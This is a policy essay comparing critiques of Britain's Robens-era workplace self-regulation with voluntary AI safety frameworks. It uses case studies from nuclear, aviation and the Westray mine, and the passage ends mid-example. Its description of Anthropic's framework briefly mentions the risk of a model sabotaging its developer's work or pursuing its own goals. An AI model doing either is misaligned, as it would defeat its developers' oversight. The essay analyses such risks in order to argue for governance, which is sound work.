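# Lessons from critiques of industrial self-regulation for voluntary AI safety frameworks

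## What did the Robens report propose, and what are AI safety frameworks?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely decide for themselves how to keep those models from causing severe harm. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. This is self-regulation, in which those who create a risk also decide how to control it. Self-regulation can be purely voluntary, as most safety frameworks have been, or backed by law.

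In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens published a report on workplace safety (the Robens report) that called for "a more effectively self-regulating system". Two years later Parliament enacted most of its proposals in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act), which is still in force. Lawyers, sociologists and trade unionists objected that the committee had assumed a common interest between employers and workers, overlooked the conflict between profit and safety, and relied on weak enforcement and scarce expertise. AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, but researchers can test these objections against Britain's fifty years of experience with self-regulation backed by law.

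### Britain around 1970

At the end of the 1960s, work killed about 1,000 people a year in Britain and injured at least half a million. The government put the cost at 23 million lost working days, or £200 million, a year, according to the historian Christopher Sirrs in *Accidents and Apathy* (2015). The death rate among factory workers had fallen by about three-quarters since the first decade of the century, but the number of accidents that factories reported began to climb in 1959. On the day the Robens report came out, the Labour spokesman Reg Prentice put the 1971 total at over 268,000, much higher than ten years before (Hansard, 1972).

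British workplace safety law had developed piecemeal since 1802, often in response to particular disasters. After a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people, Parliament passed an Act about colliery tips. By 1970 there were nine main Acts and, by Sirrs's count, more than 500 sets of regulations. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) gives the committee's figure of "nearly 500". Seven inspectorates in five government departments enforced the Acts and regulations. A chemical plant might have to satisfy several conflicting statutes, while hospitals and schools fell outside the law. About 8 million workers, almost a third of the working population, had no statutory protection, though *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) gives a range of 5 to 8 million.

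Barbara Castle, the Labour minister responsible for employment, appointed the committee in May 1970. Its chairman had been a trade union official, a Labour MP and briefly Minister of Labour, and at the time he ran the nationalised coal industry. He was a controversial choice because the public inquiry into the Aberfan disaster had strongly criticised him and his Coal Board, but Victor Feather, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, had suggested him. The other six members included an industrialist, a trade unionist, a Conservative MP and a law professor. The committee took written evidence from 183 organisations and individuals and visited Canada, Sweden, West Germany and the United States.

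The Robens committee concluded that apathy was the most important single cause of accidents, and that detailed law increased apathy by encouraging people to see safety as the government's job. They wrote that responsibility should move to "those who create the risks and those who work with them". They thought employers and workers could share it because the two sides had a greater "natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters.

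### What the committee proposed and what Parliament enacted

The committee wanted to replace the nine Acts with a single one, built on a short statement of general duties and covering nearly everyone at work. This is goal-setting law, which states the result and leaves the method to the company. Parliament agreed, and Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to members of the public whom the business may put at risk. Section 6 requires anyone who designs or makes equipment for use at work to test it and to carry out any research necessary to discover its dangers.

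The general duties depend heavily on the qualification "reasonably practicable", which Ashton describes as the concession needed to secure the duties at all. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which has inspected British workplaces since 1975, explains the phrase in *The law*, its guidance for businesses, as a balance between the level of risk and the money, time or trouble needed to control it. The balance favours safety, because the Court of Appeal held in 1949 that an employer may leave a risk alone only where the sacrifice needed to control it is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an accused company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

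The committee also recommended that employers put their safety policy in writing. It did not expect the best firms to need this, but it wanted "small pressures in the right direction" to bring the others up to their level. Section 2(3) requires a written statement of the employer's general policy on safety and of the arrangements for carrying it out. The employer must revise the statement as often as appropriate and bring it to all employees' notice. Kevin Myers (2022), a former HSE official, recalls in *Unravelling the maze* that HSE at first refused to supply a template because it believed that the value lay in thinking the policy through and feared that firms would copy one out. The committee also wanted companies to publish prescribed information about accidents and prevention in their annual reports. Parliament created a power to require this, but no minister ever used it, and Parliament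 repealed it in 1985.

Parliament gave workers a larger role than the Robens committee had proposed. The committee recommended only a general duty to consult employees, and thought that compulsory safety representatives and committees might be "rather too rigid". The 1974 Act allowed ministers to give recognised trade unions the right to appoint safety representatives, and unions had that right from 1977. Employers must consult these representatives and, in cases that regulations specify, set up a safety committee if the representatives ask for one.

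The committee preferred codes of practice to regulations for the detail beneath the general duties, because experts could revise a code more easily. Parliament gave these codes an unusual legal status. A company does not commit an offence merely by departing from an approved code. But if it is prosecuted under the duty the code relates to, the court must treat the relevant breach as proved unless the company satisfies the court that it met the duty in some other way.

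The committee wanted a single national authority to run the system, but Parliament created two bodies. The Health and Safety Commission made policy. It had a chairman and six to nine other members, and the minister had to consult employers' organisations about three of them and workers' organisations about another three. In practice, this meant consulting the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) and the Trades Union Congress (TUC). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), staffed by civil servants, handled inspection and enforcement.

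The committee wanted inspectors mainly to give advice, with prosecution reserved for offences of a "flagrant, wilful or reckless nature". This approach, called compliance-based enforcement, relies on persuasion and uses the courts as a last resort. But the inspectors also received new powers. An inspector can issue an improvement notice ordering a company to fix a breach of the law by a set date, or a prohibition notice stopping an activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious personal injury. A prohibition notice does not require a breach of the law, can apply to an activity that has not yet begun, and takes effect at once if the danger is imminent. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

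Criminal penalties backed the notices. Magistrates could fine an offender up to £400, compared with earlier maximums of £50 to £300, and the higher courts could impose unlimited fines. Anyone who defied a prohibition notice, or carried on an activity without the licence it required, faced up to two years in prison. Directors and managers were personally liable if they had consented to an offence or caused it through neglect. Inspectors could enter premises, question staff, take samples and demand documents.

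The committee also recommended licensing for particularly hazardous materials, because it did not want to rely on general duties for them. This bears on AI because even the founding document of British self-regulation called for stricter control of the greatest dangers. Britain now has several permissioning regimes, under which a hazardous activity needs a licence from a regulator, or needs the regulator to accept or assess a written safety submission.

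All of this self-regulation operated within criminal law and was never purely voluntary. "We are not advocating a slacker approach," the committee wrote. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, one peer who supported the report said that self-regulation did not mean leaving companies "entirely to their own devices", because a statutory duty would give them a reason to act. Critics of the system have mostly complained that the state seldom used its powers, whereas for much of the AI industry's short history the state had no comparable powers.

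### How a safety framework works

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework from a major AI developer, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks. The dangers it covers include AI that speeds up AI research itself.

The starting point is a threat, an account of how a model could lead to disaster. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, describes one such threat, that a model able to do the work of AI researchers would advance development faster than people can deal with the new risks.

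The company uses the threat to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers the danger serious enough to require more protection. In the version of the policy that took effect in May 2026, the threshold is AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of advances at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. Readers pointed out that "doubling" could refer either to progress in what AI systems can do or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the former. The two could differ greatly because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same scarce computing power, in which case AI progress would be much less than twice as fast.

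The company then tests the model against the threshold. Testers give it tasks and try to get its best performance, for instance by having it reason step by step or by taking the best of many attempts, because careless testing makes a model look weaker than it is. For some thresholds, no test is conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

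When a model crosses a threshold, safeguards are required. For the research threshold that applied to Opus 4.6, the safeguard was largely a written argument in which Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The safeguards against weapons-making are more concrete. Anthropic's 2024 plans included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, a slower review of conversations afterwards, and rapid fixes when someone finds a way to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. They also included tight limits on which employees can access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

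The last step is deciding whether to release the model. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities fell well short of the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company could deploy it only with the required safeguards in place and a follow-up assessment to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 because it judged that the model fell below the research threshold. Because it had doubts, it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

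A promise of this form is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the company will put stated safeguards in place. People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a promise, and the company need not add the safeguards until there is evidence of the danger. For the promise to work, someone has to judge whether a model has reached the stated level and make sure the safeguards are then put in place. In a voluntary framework the company does both, and it may also change the terms, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

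### How frameworks spread

Other developers soon followed. Before the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

A few days later, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned what three companies had done into something close to an industry norm. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep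 its models below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but set no penalty for breaking them and assigned no inspector to check compliance.

By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published a framework: the three pioneers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Some laws, including a 2025 California statute, now require the largest developers to publish one. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, including where to set the thresholds.

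The closest British equivalent to an AI safety framework is the employer's written safety policy. In both, a company describes the risks it creates and its arrangements for controlling them. Under the 1974 Act, however, the written policy is one requirement among many, and an employer that fails to produce it commits an offence. The Act's general duty to protect the public, its inspectors' right of entry and their power to halt dangerous work have only patchy equivalents for AI.

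### The critics and their objections

The Robens report was well received. The TUC and the CBI wrote jointly to the government to ask for early legislation, and both main parties supported the resulting Act. Sirrs finds that the report had few critics at the time and that they mostly attacked particular points.

Some of the criticisms were still fundamental. The TUC welcomed the report as a whole, but it had told the committee that general duties were harder to enforce than specific rules, and had asked for more inspectors and higher fines. W. H. Thompson, a solicitor consulted by some 10,000 injured workers a year, gave evidence that the existing factory law was not enforced in practice. Ashton notes that the Labour peer Lady Summerskill feared irresponsible employers would use the voluntary approach to escape their obligations. Patrick Kinnersly, who wrote a safety handbook for workers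 called *The Hazards of Work* (1973), dismissed the identity of interest as "a dangerous myth". In *Safety or Profit* (1973), the sociologists Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong argued that talk of apathy left out the relations between employers and workers under which accidents happen. Anthony Woolf titled his article in the *Industrial Law Journal* that year "The Wrong Approach".

Later writers could look at the report's results. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government* (1995), judged that the search for consensus had given the committee a distorted view of rules and enforcement, "almost a starry-eyed" one. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued in 2010 that the system depends on pressure from inspectors and organised workers, and decays when either stops applying it. They called this process regulatory degradation. Matthias Beck and Charles Woolfson pointed out that the committee's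 language resembled that of later governments determined to deregulate.

Taken out of the factory and put in general terms, the objections to self-regulation are these:

- Companies do not share an interest in safety with the people they put at risk, or share it only up to a point.
- When safety costs money or time, production comes first.
- Broad goals leave a company to decide what its own duties mean, and a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them.
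- Companies let their safety promises slide when no law compels them to keep them.
- Inspectors who rely on persuasion, and who are too few, give companies little reason to fear the law.
- Hardly anyone outside the company has the knowledge and the access to check what it claims about safety.

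## What is the case for letting companies regulate their own safety?

The Robens committee thought poorly of how British firms managed safety, and thought too many of them treated accidents as bad luck. The committee still favoured self-regulation because they believed the state could not manage safety for companies, however many rules it wrote or inspectors it hired. Defenders of AI safety frameworks make a similar argument today.

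### The limits of detailed rules

Many of the rules were out of date. The Robens committee found regulations from 1902 on making felt hats, from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and from 1921 on a lead-making process that nobody used any more. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants. A new regulation took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and Ashton notes one that took fifteen. Companies were also storing far more explosive and flammable material than before. Ammonium nitrate and liquefied petroleum gas were at least as dangerous as the substances covered by the explosives and petroleum Acts, but those Acts did not apply to them. Officials from several departments had been discussing the problem since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusion.

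Even up-to-date rules would have missed most accidents. The law dealt mainly with physical conditions such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation, but about four-fifths of the accidents reported under the Factories Act had everyday causes: handling materials, falling, bumping into things, being hit by falling objects or misusing hand tools. The committee heard that perhaps one in six of these "common accidents" involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and judged that clear breaches caused only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents. They attributed most of the accidents to working habits, untidy sites and human error, so they did not think more regulations would have helped.

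Inspectors also believed they had already made the easy gains. Machine guards had prevented many serious accidents, but once most factories had them, further rules about guards could save few lives. The committee suspected that safety had reached "some sort of plateau". They saw little hope in more frequent inspection either. Britain had hundreds of thousands of workplaces, and an inspector could visit each one only occasionally, while managers, supervisors and workers were there every day.

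The committee's boldest claim was that, if official rules bred apathy, a company that had to work out its own risks would look for dangers before anyone got hurt. The committee had visited one firm whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's average. The firm's board had set safety objectives, and the firm paid new workers a bonus for passing a safety test, held monthly safety meetings in every department and insisted on clearance certificates for new equipment. That is good evidence of what a committed company can achieve, but we can learn little from it about what an average company would do if left to itself.

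Supporters say the 1974 Act changed how companies behaved. In *How Robens super-charged the safety system*, a Safety Management magazine article for the Robens report's fiftieth anniversary, the former inspector David Eves recalls that larger companies increasingly invited inspectors to explain the new duties to their managers, and that the number of trained safety officers grew. If he is right, companies took more initiative after Parliament gave them new legal duties, which is evidence for self-regulation backed by law.

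Only the committee's claims about diminishing returns and attitudes are reasons to avoid more inspection and prosecution, and it had much less evidence for those claims. Its other arguments are reasons to write better law. If rules go out of date, Parliament can write rules that last longer, and an accident that breaches no rule may mean that a rule is missing. Goal-setting law deals with both problems, because a duty to keep people safe applies to new technology and to untidy building sites.

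### Why officials found the argument convincing

Sirrs traced the committee's ideas through government, union and employer archives and found that the claim about diminishing returns came from the Factory Inspectorate. Its chief inspector, John Plumbe, was one of the first people to address the committee, in July 1970. He said that more prosecutions would be counterproductive because each would make less of an impression on the public. According to Sirrs, this belief "received no critical scrutiny" and went directly into the report. The inspectorate had also suggested that a mass of detailed law might inhibit self-help by industry, and the committee reached an almost identical conclusion.

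The committee relied heavily on the Department of Employment, which ran the inspectorate, wrote background papers for them and provided the head of their secretariat. Like the department, the CBI wanted a law based on general duties, and the committee were sympathetic. C. R. Dale of the TUC told them in August 1970 that Britain had too little enforcement, not too many regulations. The committee seem to have dismissed this quickly. By January 1971, seventeen months before they signed the report, they had agreed that legislation could achieve only so much.

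Robens had made up his mind even earlier. In a 1970 book, he predicted that the need for inspectors and enforcement would "virtually disappear" once managers treated safety as part of efficiency. Ashton, who is broadly sympathetic to the report, concludes that the government too had chosen the general approach and much of the detail before it appointed the committee.

Self-regulation suited British inspectors and ministers. Inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century, partly because they had few resources and were reluctant to prosecute middle-class businessmen, many of whom were also magistrates. Ministers were worried about productivity. In 1965 output per worker was 32% higher in West Germany and 84% higher in the United States than in Britain. Accidents and occupational disease also lost Britain about ten times as many working days as strikes did. Robens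 offered a way to improve safety and efficiency together. He also offered a way out of a political deadlock, since ministers had been consulting unions and employers about a new law since 1967 and had reached little agreement.

The inspectors knew British factories well and may still have been right, but they were judging their own way of working. Sirrs describes no attempt at the obvious test, which was to compare similar workplaces that had received more and less inspection. The recent record was also discouraging, as the voluntary safety committees of the 1960s had spread quickly only after ministers threatened to legislate.

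Even the plateau was doubtful. The committee saw no clear trend in deaths between 1961 and 1970, but Spence (2022), HSE's former chief statistician, found in *What difference did Robens make?* that deaths in the committee's own figures fell fairly steadily, by about a third. Reported accidents of all kinds did rise in the early 1960s, but employers were failing to report about 40% of the factory accidents they should have, so some of the rise may have come from better reporting.

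### Has work become safer since 1974?

British workplaces are much safer than they were in 1974, when, according to the safety charity RoSPA, about 651 employees died in accidents at work. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports that 126 workers were killed in the year to March 2026, provisionally the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years. The rate was 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers. The improvement is larger than these totals suggest, because the 1974 figure left out the self-employed, who made up about a third of the recent deaths.

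Spence adjusted the figures to cover the same groups throughout and found that the death rate fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, an average of 4.8% a year. Most of the fall came before 2010. The rate then levelled off, although HSE's latest analysis suggests it has kept falling slowly.

The 1974 Act did not cause all of this decline, since deaths were already falling by about 3.5% a year in the 1960s. If that pace had continued for another 45 years, the rate would have dropped by about 80%. The actual rate ended up roughly two-fifths below that level, a substantial difference, but one that includes the effect of everything else that changed after 1974. The Act's effect may have been larger than this comparison suggests if the committee was right that the earlier progress was about to stall.

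Spence also found long-running figures for seven large industrial economies besides Britain, and in most of them deaths fell about as fast.

| Country | Period | Average yearly change in the rate of fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990–2015 | −7.2% |
| Great Britain | 1974–2019/20 | −4.8% |
| Poland | 1975–2015 | −4.7% |
| Canada | 1985–2018 | −4.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2019 | −4.5% |
| France | 1974–2015 | −4.4% |
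| Japan | 1979–2020 | −4.2% |
| United States | 1992–2018 | −1.1% |

Poland almost matched Britain despite spending the first third of the period under communist rule, so a country could make similar progress without the British system. Spence assumed that none of the other countries had a system like Britain's, but did not examine their laws. Sirrs mentions that Canada adopted the Robens approach. If others did too, the comparison understates what the approach achieved.

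Britain's workplace death rate is also low by international standards. After adjusting for the mix of industries, the United Kingdom had 0.61 deaths per 100,000 employees in 2018, against an EU average of 1.17. But the Robens committee observed in 1972 that Britain already compared well with most industrial countries, so its position today is weak evidence that the law that followed was effective.

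The decline of heavy industry explains part of the fall. Mining and quarrying alone killed about 150 workers a year in the late 1960s, roughly as many as were killed at work across the whole economy in the late 2010s. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 27% to 8% over the period. The rate of non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Researchers at the University of Warwick estimated that changes in the jobs people did would have cut that rate by about 20% on their own, some 60% of the improvement.

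The loss of industrial jobs does not explain why Britain did better than most other rich countries on non-fatal injuries, because they lost industrial jobs too. From 1986/87 the British rate fell by 4.0% a year, compared with 3.0% in the United States, 2.4% in France and 2.0% in Spain, although Germany's fell faster, by 4.4%. This is the best statistical evidence for the British system, but the series starts twelve years after the Act, and Spence had to combine employers' reports with a household survey to produce it.

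Technology and medicine must have helped as well. The Robens committee gave both as reasons for the improvement before 1970, and Spence adds that better emergency care may have made injuries less severe, but does not estimate the effect. Lyddon (2019), in *Health and safety*, notes that Europe became the main source of new British safety law between 1980 and 1995, so the later figures reflect European rules as well as the 1974 Act.

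Employers under-report minor injuries, but they can rarely hide a death, and Spence treats the figures for deaths as reliable. The bigger problem is that HSE's count excludes deaths from road accidents and disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number of workers killed in accidents. Some of these deaths are a legacy of the old system. Many of the 2,146 people who died in 2024 of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had breathed in the fibres before the 1980s, according to HSE (2026). Spence could not say whether the 1974 system had improved workers' health. Others judge the whole record harshly. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, praised a book subtitled "50 years of regulatory failure" for its account of the system's "stark deficiencies".

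Spence concludes that the new system contributed to the fall in injuries, especially non-fatal ones. That seems fair, although he was writing for *Reflections on Robens*, a project run by retired HSE officials, and his figures on deaths support a fairly modest effect. He also left out catastrophic accidents, which are too rare for this kind of analysis and are the main concern of AI safety frameworks. Several happened under the 1974 Act, including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

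### Peer inspection in the American nuclear industry

Some of the best evidence for self-regulation comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

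INPO's members help write its performance standards and commit to meeting them, and INPO sends teams of their peers to inspect their plants. Jack Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thinks these teams are better than government inspectors because they consist of experienced plant operators who know where to look for trouble. The power companies also gave INPO "ample authority" to put pressure on individual members, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

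Nuclear companies have strong financial reasons to cooperate on safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, every operator must help pay for a major accident at any plant. The blogger Aashish Reddy points out that this gives each company a stake in how safely the others run their reactors. Devanney adds that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The NRC says the companies support INPO because they know one operator's mistakes can damage the whole industry.

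INPO has always operated alongside a regulator. The NRC licenses plants, sets standards, inspects and fines companies that break the rules, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. This makes it hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to INPO, and suggests that INPO is a poor argument for self-regulation alone. In 2010 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

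### Shared reports in aviation

Aviation relies more on shared information. Aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses without fear of punishment, so others can learn from them before anyone dies. Filing a report is voluntary, but any organisation that runs a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, must include a system for such reports, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). A pilot writing for CircleID recommends the American Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for AI incidents. It keeps individual reports confidential but opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot.

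The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) proposes an AI version of the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It attributes aviation's record to safety data, to cooperation among industry, labour and government, and to an understanding that companies do not compete on safety.

Sharing reports does little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Between October 2021 and December 2024 there had been 15,214 reports of helicopters and aeroplanes flying close to each other near the airport. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who led the accident investigation agency, noted that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had three years of voluntary safety reports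 from companies and pilots and had not acted on them (AIN, 2025).

Aviation companies wanted law as well as cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that industry leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they thought aviation would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from both industries. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks without overburdening the companies. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum set up by leading AI developers, and two are for national regulators.

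The pressures that make INPO effective are mostly weaker in AI. A disaster caused by one developer's model would probably hurt the others, through public anger and new restrictions. But American AI developers do not have to pay for one another's accidents or hold an operating licence, as nuclear plants must. An AI body that copied INPO's inspections would have much less power over a company that ignored the results.

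### The same arguments for AI safety frameworks

Speed is a stronger argument for self-regulation in AI than it was in British factories. Around 1970, British regulations took five years to make. At that pace, a government that began drafting a rule in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first framework, would finish in September 2028. Anthropic completely rewrote that framework in less than half that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes auditing models before release as "a moving target" because AI changes so quickly. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

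This is a good reason not to write today's tests into statute, but it does not show that frameworks should be purely voluntary. A government could follow the Robens model by requiring developers to control severe risks and leaving the choice of tests to a code of practice.

Defenders can also argue that AI companies know most about their own models, because they build them, can study them before release and employ many of the people best able to find their dangers. Outsiders who know less may write bad rules. RAND, which examined seven American security compliance schemes, warns that overly strict security requirements for AI could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. But RAND also questions whether self-regulation is adequate when companies are competing and their approaches are inconsistent. Expertise is a strong reason to have companies design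 tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear, since that is not a technical question.

Finally, voluntary frameworks can be trial runs for later law. Britain's written safety policies began this way. The Robens committee found that many firms already had such policies, called those of British Steel and Procter & Gamble excellent, and recommended that the law require firms to have one. AI frameworks are following a similar path. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes many new and updated frameworks around the time of the French summit in February 2025. When California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers later that year, its legislators had several working examples to compare.

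Without such trials, governments may not act until something terrible happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale only after a drug containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. A trial is useful only if someone can judge the results, though. The Robens committee could visit companies and compare their accident rates with those of their industries, but there are no comparable figures for the severe harms that AI frameworks are supposed to prevent.

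## Do companies share an interest in safety with the people they put at risk?

The Robens committee recommended self-regulation partly because it believed that employers and workers both want safe workplaces, so the state can leave most decisions to them. The committee saw a greater "natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters. That is a modest claim, since employers and workers could agree more about safety than about wages and still disagree a good deal. But the committee also wrote in its report that there was "no legitimate scope for 'bargaining'" over safety, only for discussion, joint inspection and working out solutions together. This is a much stronger claim, because employers and workers would have nothing to bargain over only if they wanted very nearly the same thing.

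### What the critics objected to

Patrick Kinnersly called the idea that companies and workers have the same interest in safety a "dangerous myth" because he thought it supported another myth, that carelessness causes most accidents and that accidents would stop if everyone "pulls together". Someone who believes this will look for careless people and have little reason to ask whether the production line runs too fast or whether the firm has put off buying a machine guard.

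Sirrs, who quotes Kinnersly, thinks critics who accuse the committee of blaming workers have overlooked half of what it wrote, since it held managers at least equally responsible. It told employers to look first to their own attitudes, and warned that a board's good intentions were useless if managers further down thought only about production. The committee therefore knew that managers could neglect safety for production, but it blamed inattention, which it thought better management could fix. Its critics saw a conflict of interest, in which even an attentive manager might put production first.

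Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, call the idea of a shared interest in safety an unsupported assumption. They belong to a school of researchers who see regulation as the outcome of a struggle between "essentially antagonistic social forces". In their view, people who describe safety as a matter of consensus assume that most companies obey the law most of the time and that power is spread widely enough for workers to be heard. If the employer holds most of the power, workers may go along with a decision because they cannot change it, and an observer may mistake this for agreement.

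"Antagonistic" seems too strong a word for employers' and workers' interests in safety. A pay rise moves money from the employer to the worker, whereas an explosion hurts both, and some precautions pay for themselves. Tombs and Whyte also acknowledge that the committee did not rely on goodwill alone but expected unions and inspectors to put pressure on employers who broke the law. Their criticism, however, requires only that employers and workers would give up different amounts for safety.

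### Disliking accidents and paying to prevent them

People who discuss whether employers and workers share an interest in safety often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that both dislike accidents, which is true. An accident stops work, damages equipment and may leave the firm without a skilled employee, and few managers want to see anyone hurt.

The other claim is that both sides would pay the same to prevent an accident, and the critics have a strong case against it. A worker who loses a hand bears most of the loss, while the employer loses some output and perhaps pays some compensation. The employer also pays for the guard that would have saved the hand. We should therefore expect some guards to be worth their price to the worker but not to the employer. The 1974 Act requires only what is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing risk against cost. Workers and employers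 can disagree about the result, so they have something to bargain over.

Leopold and Beaumont (1983), in *Health, safety and industrial relations*, tested the committee's premise directly. They interviewed 229 members of joint safety committees at 51 UK factories, 129 from management and 100 representing employees. They asked each person how far the aims of management and unions differed on a list of subjects. The table gives the percentage who answered "completely the same".

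| Subject | Union side | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy workplace | 66% | 73% |
| Safety at work | 60% | 66% |
| Job security | 41% | 46% |
| Manning levels | 14% | 13% |
| Wages | 4% | 7% |

These answers support the committee's comparison. Only 7% of union respondents thought aims on safety were mostly or completely different, compared with 81% for wages. Reported behaviour was consistent with these answers. About two-thirds of union respondents said nobody at their plant had taken industrial action over safety in the previous two years, and over 90% of managers said the unions had called in a factory inspector very occasionally or never.

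The survey is much weaker evidence that both sides would pay the same for safety. Leopold and Beaumont asked about aims, not spending. They did find that some managers were reluctant to let the joint committee decide on large sums. One senior manager said the company would merely consult the committee about a controversial item that needed "a huge expenditure". The interviewees had also chosen, or been chosen, to work together on safety, so they may have been more inclined to agree than their colleagues.

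Kinnersly would have explained the harmony differently. Most of the employee representatives, and the vast majority of the managers, told Leopold and Beaumont that careless workers generally caused accidents. One union representative wanted management to discipline people for eating in his factory's lead department, which worried him. If both sides blame carelessness, they will agree on cheap remedies and may never find out whether they would also agree on expensive ones.

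### The Westray mine

Britain's approach became a model for workplace safety law in Canada, where critics used a mining disaster to test it. On 9 May 1992, an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed all 26 miners underground, as Eric Tucker records in *Accountability and Reform in the Aftermath of the Westray Mine Explosion*. Within six months, Tucker and fellow legal scholar Harry Glasbeek had worked out much of what had happened.

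Tucker and Glasbeek (1993), in *Death by Consensus*, examine both the decision to open the mine and the way the company ran it. They argue that the story "gives the lie" to the assumptions behind safety regulation. One of their main targets is the idea that workers and owners share the risks of production "in some roughly comparable way". To test it, they ask whether the company, as a legal form, is as neutral as people suppose. Shareholders in an ordinary limited company can lose only the money they invested, and they can spread their money over many companies, while miners risk their lives on every shift and cannot spread that risk.

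A public inquiry later blamed both the mine's owners and the government regulators. *The Road to Westray* (Tucker 1998) reports that the inquiry found that managers at Curragh Resources, which owned the mine, had "created a workplace that fostered a disregard" for safety. In *Consulted to death* (2000), Doug Smith argued more broadly that Canada's safety laws had failed because they did not confront the question of power at work.

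Westray isn't good evidence of how most companies behave, since critics chose it because it exploded. But Curragh neglected safety there even though it stood to lose its mine, and did lose it, so a shared interest in avoiding disaster did not protect the miners. A defender of the Robens committee could say that Curragh's managers had misjudged their own interests, and perhaps they had. Whether they were inattentive or knowingly gambling, the miners needed someone other than the company to insist on precautions.

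### How much of the loss does the company bear?

A company can sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe and still do too little to prevent one. Suppose a frontier developer could delay a new model to do more safety work. The delay would cost the company $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.5 percentage points.

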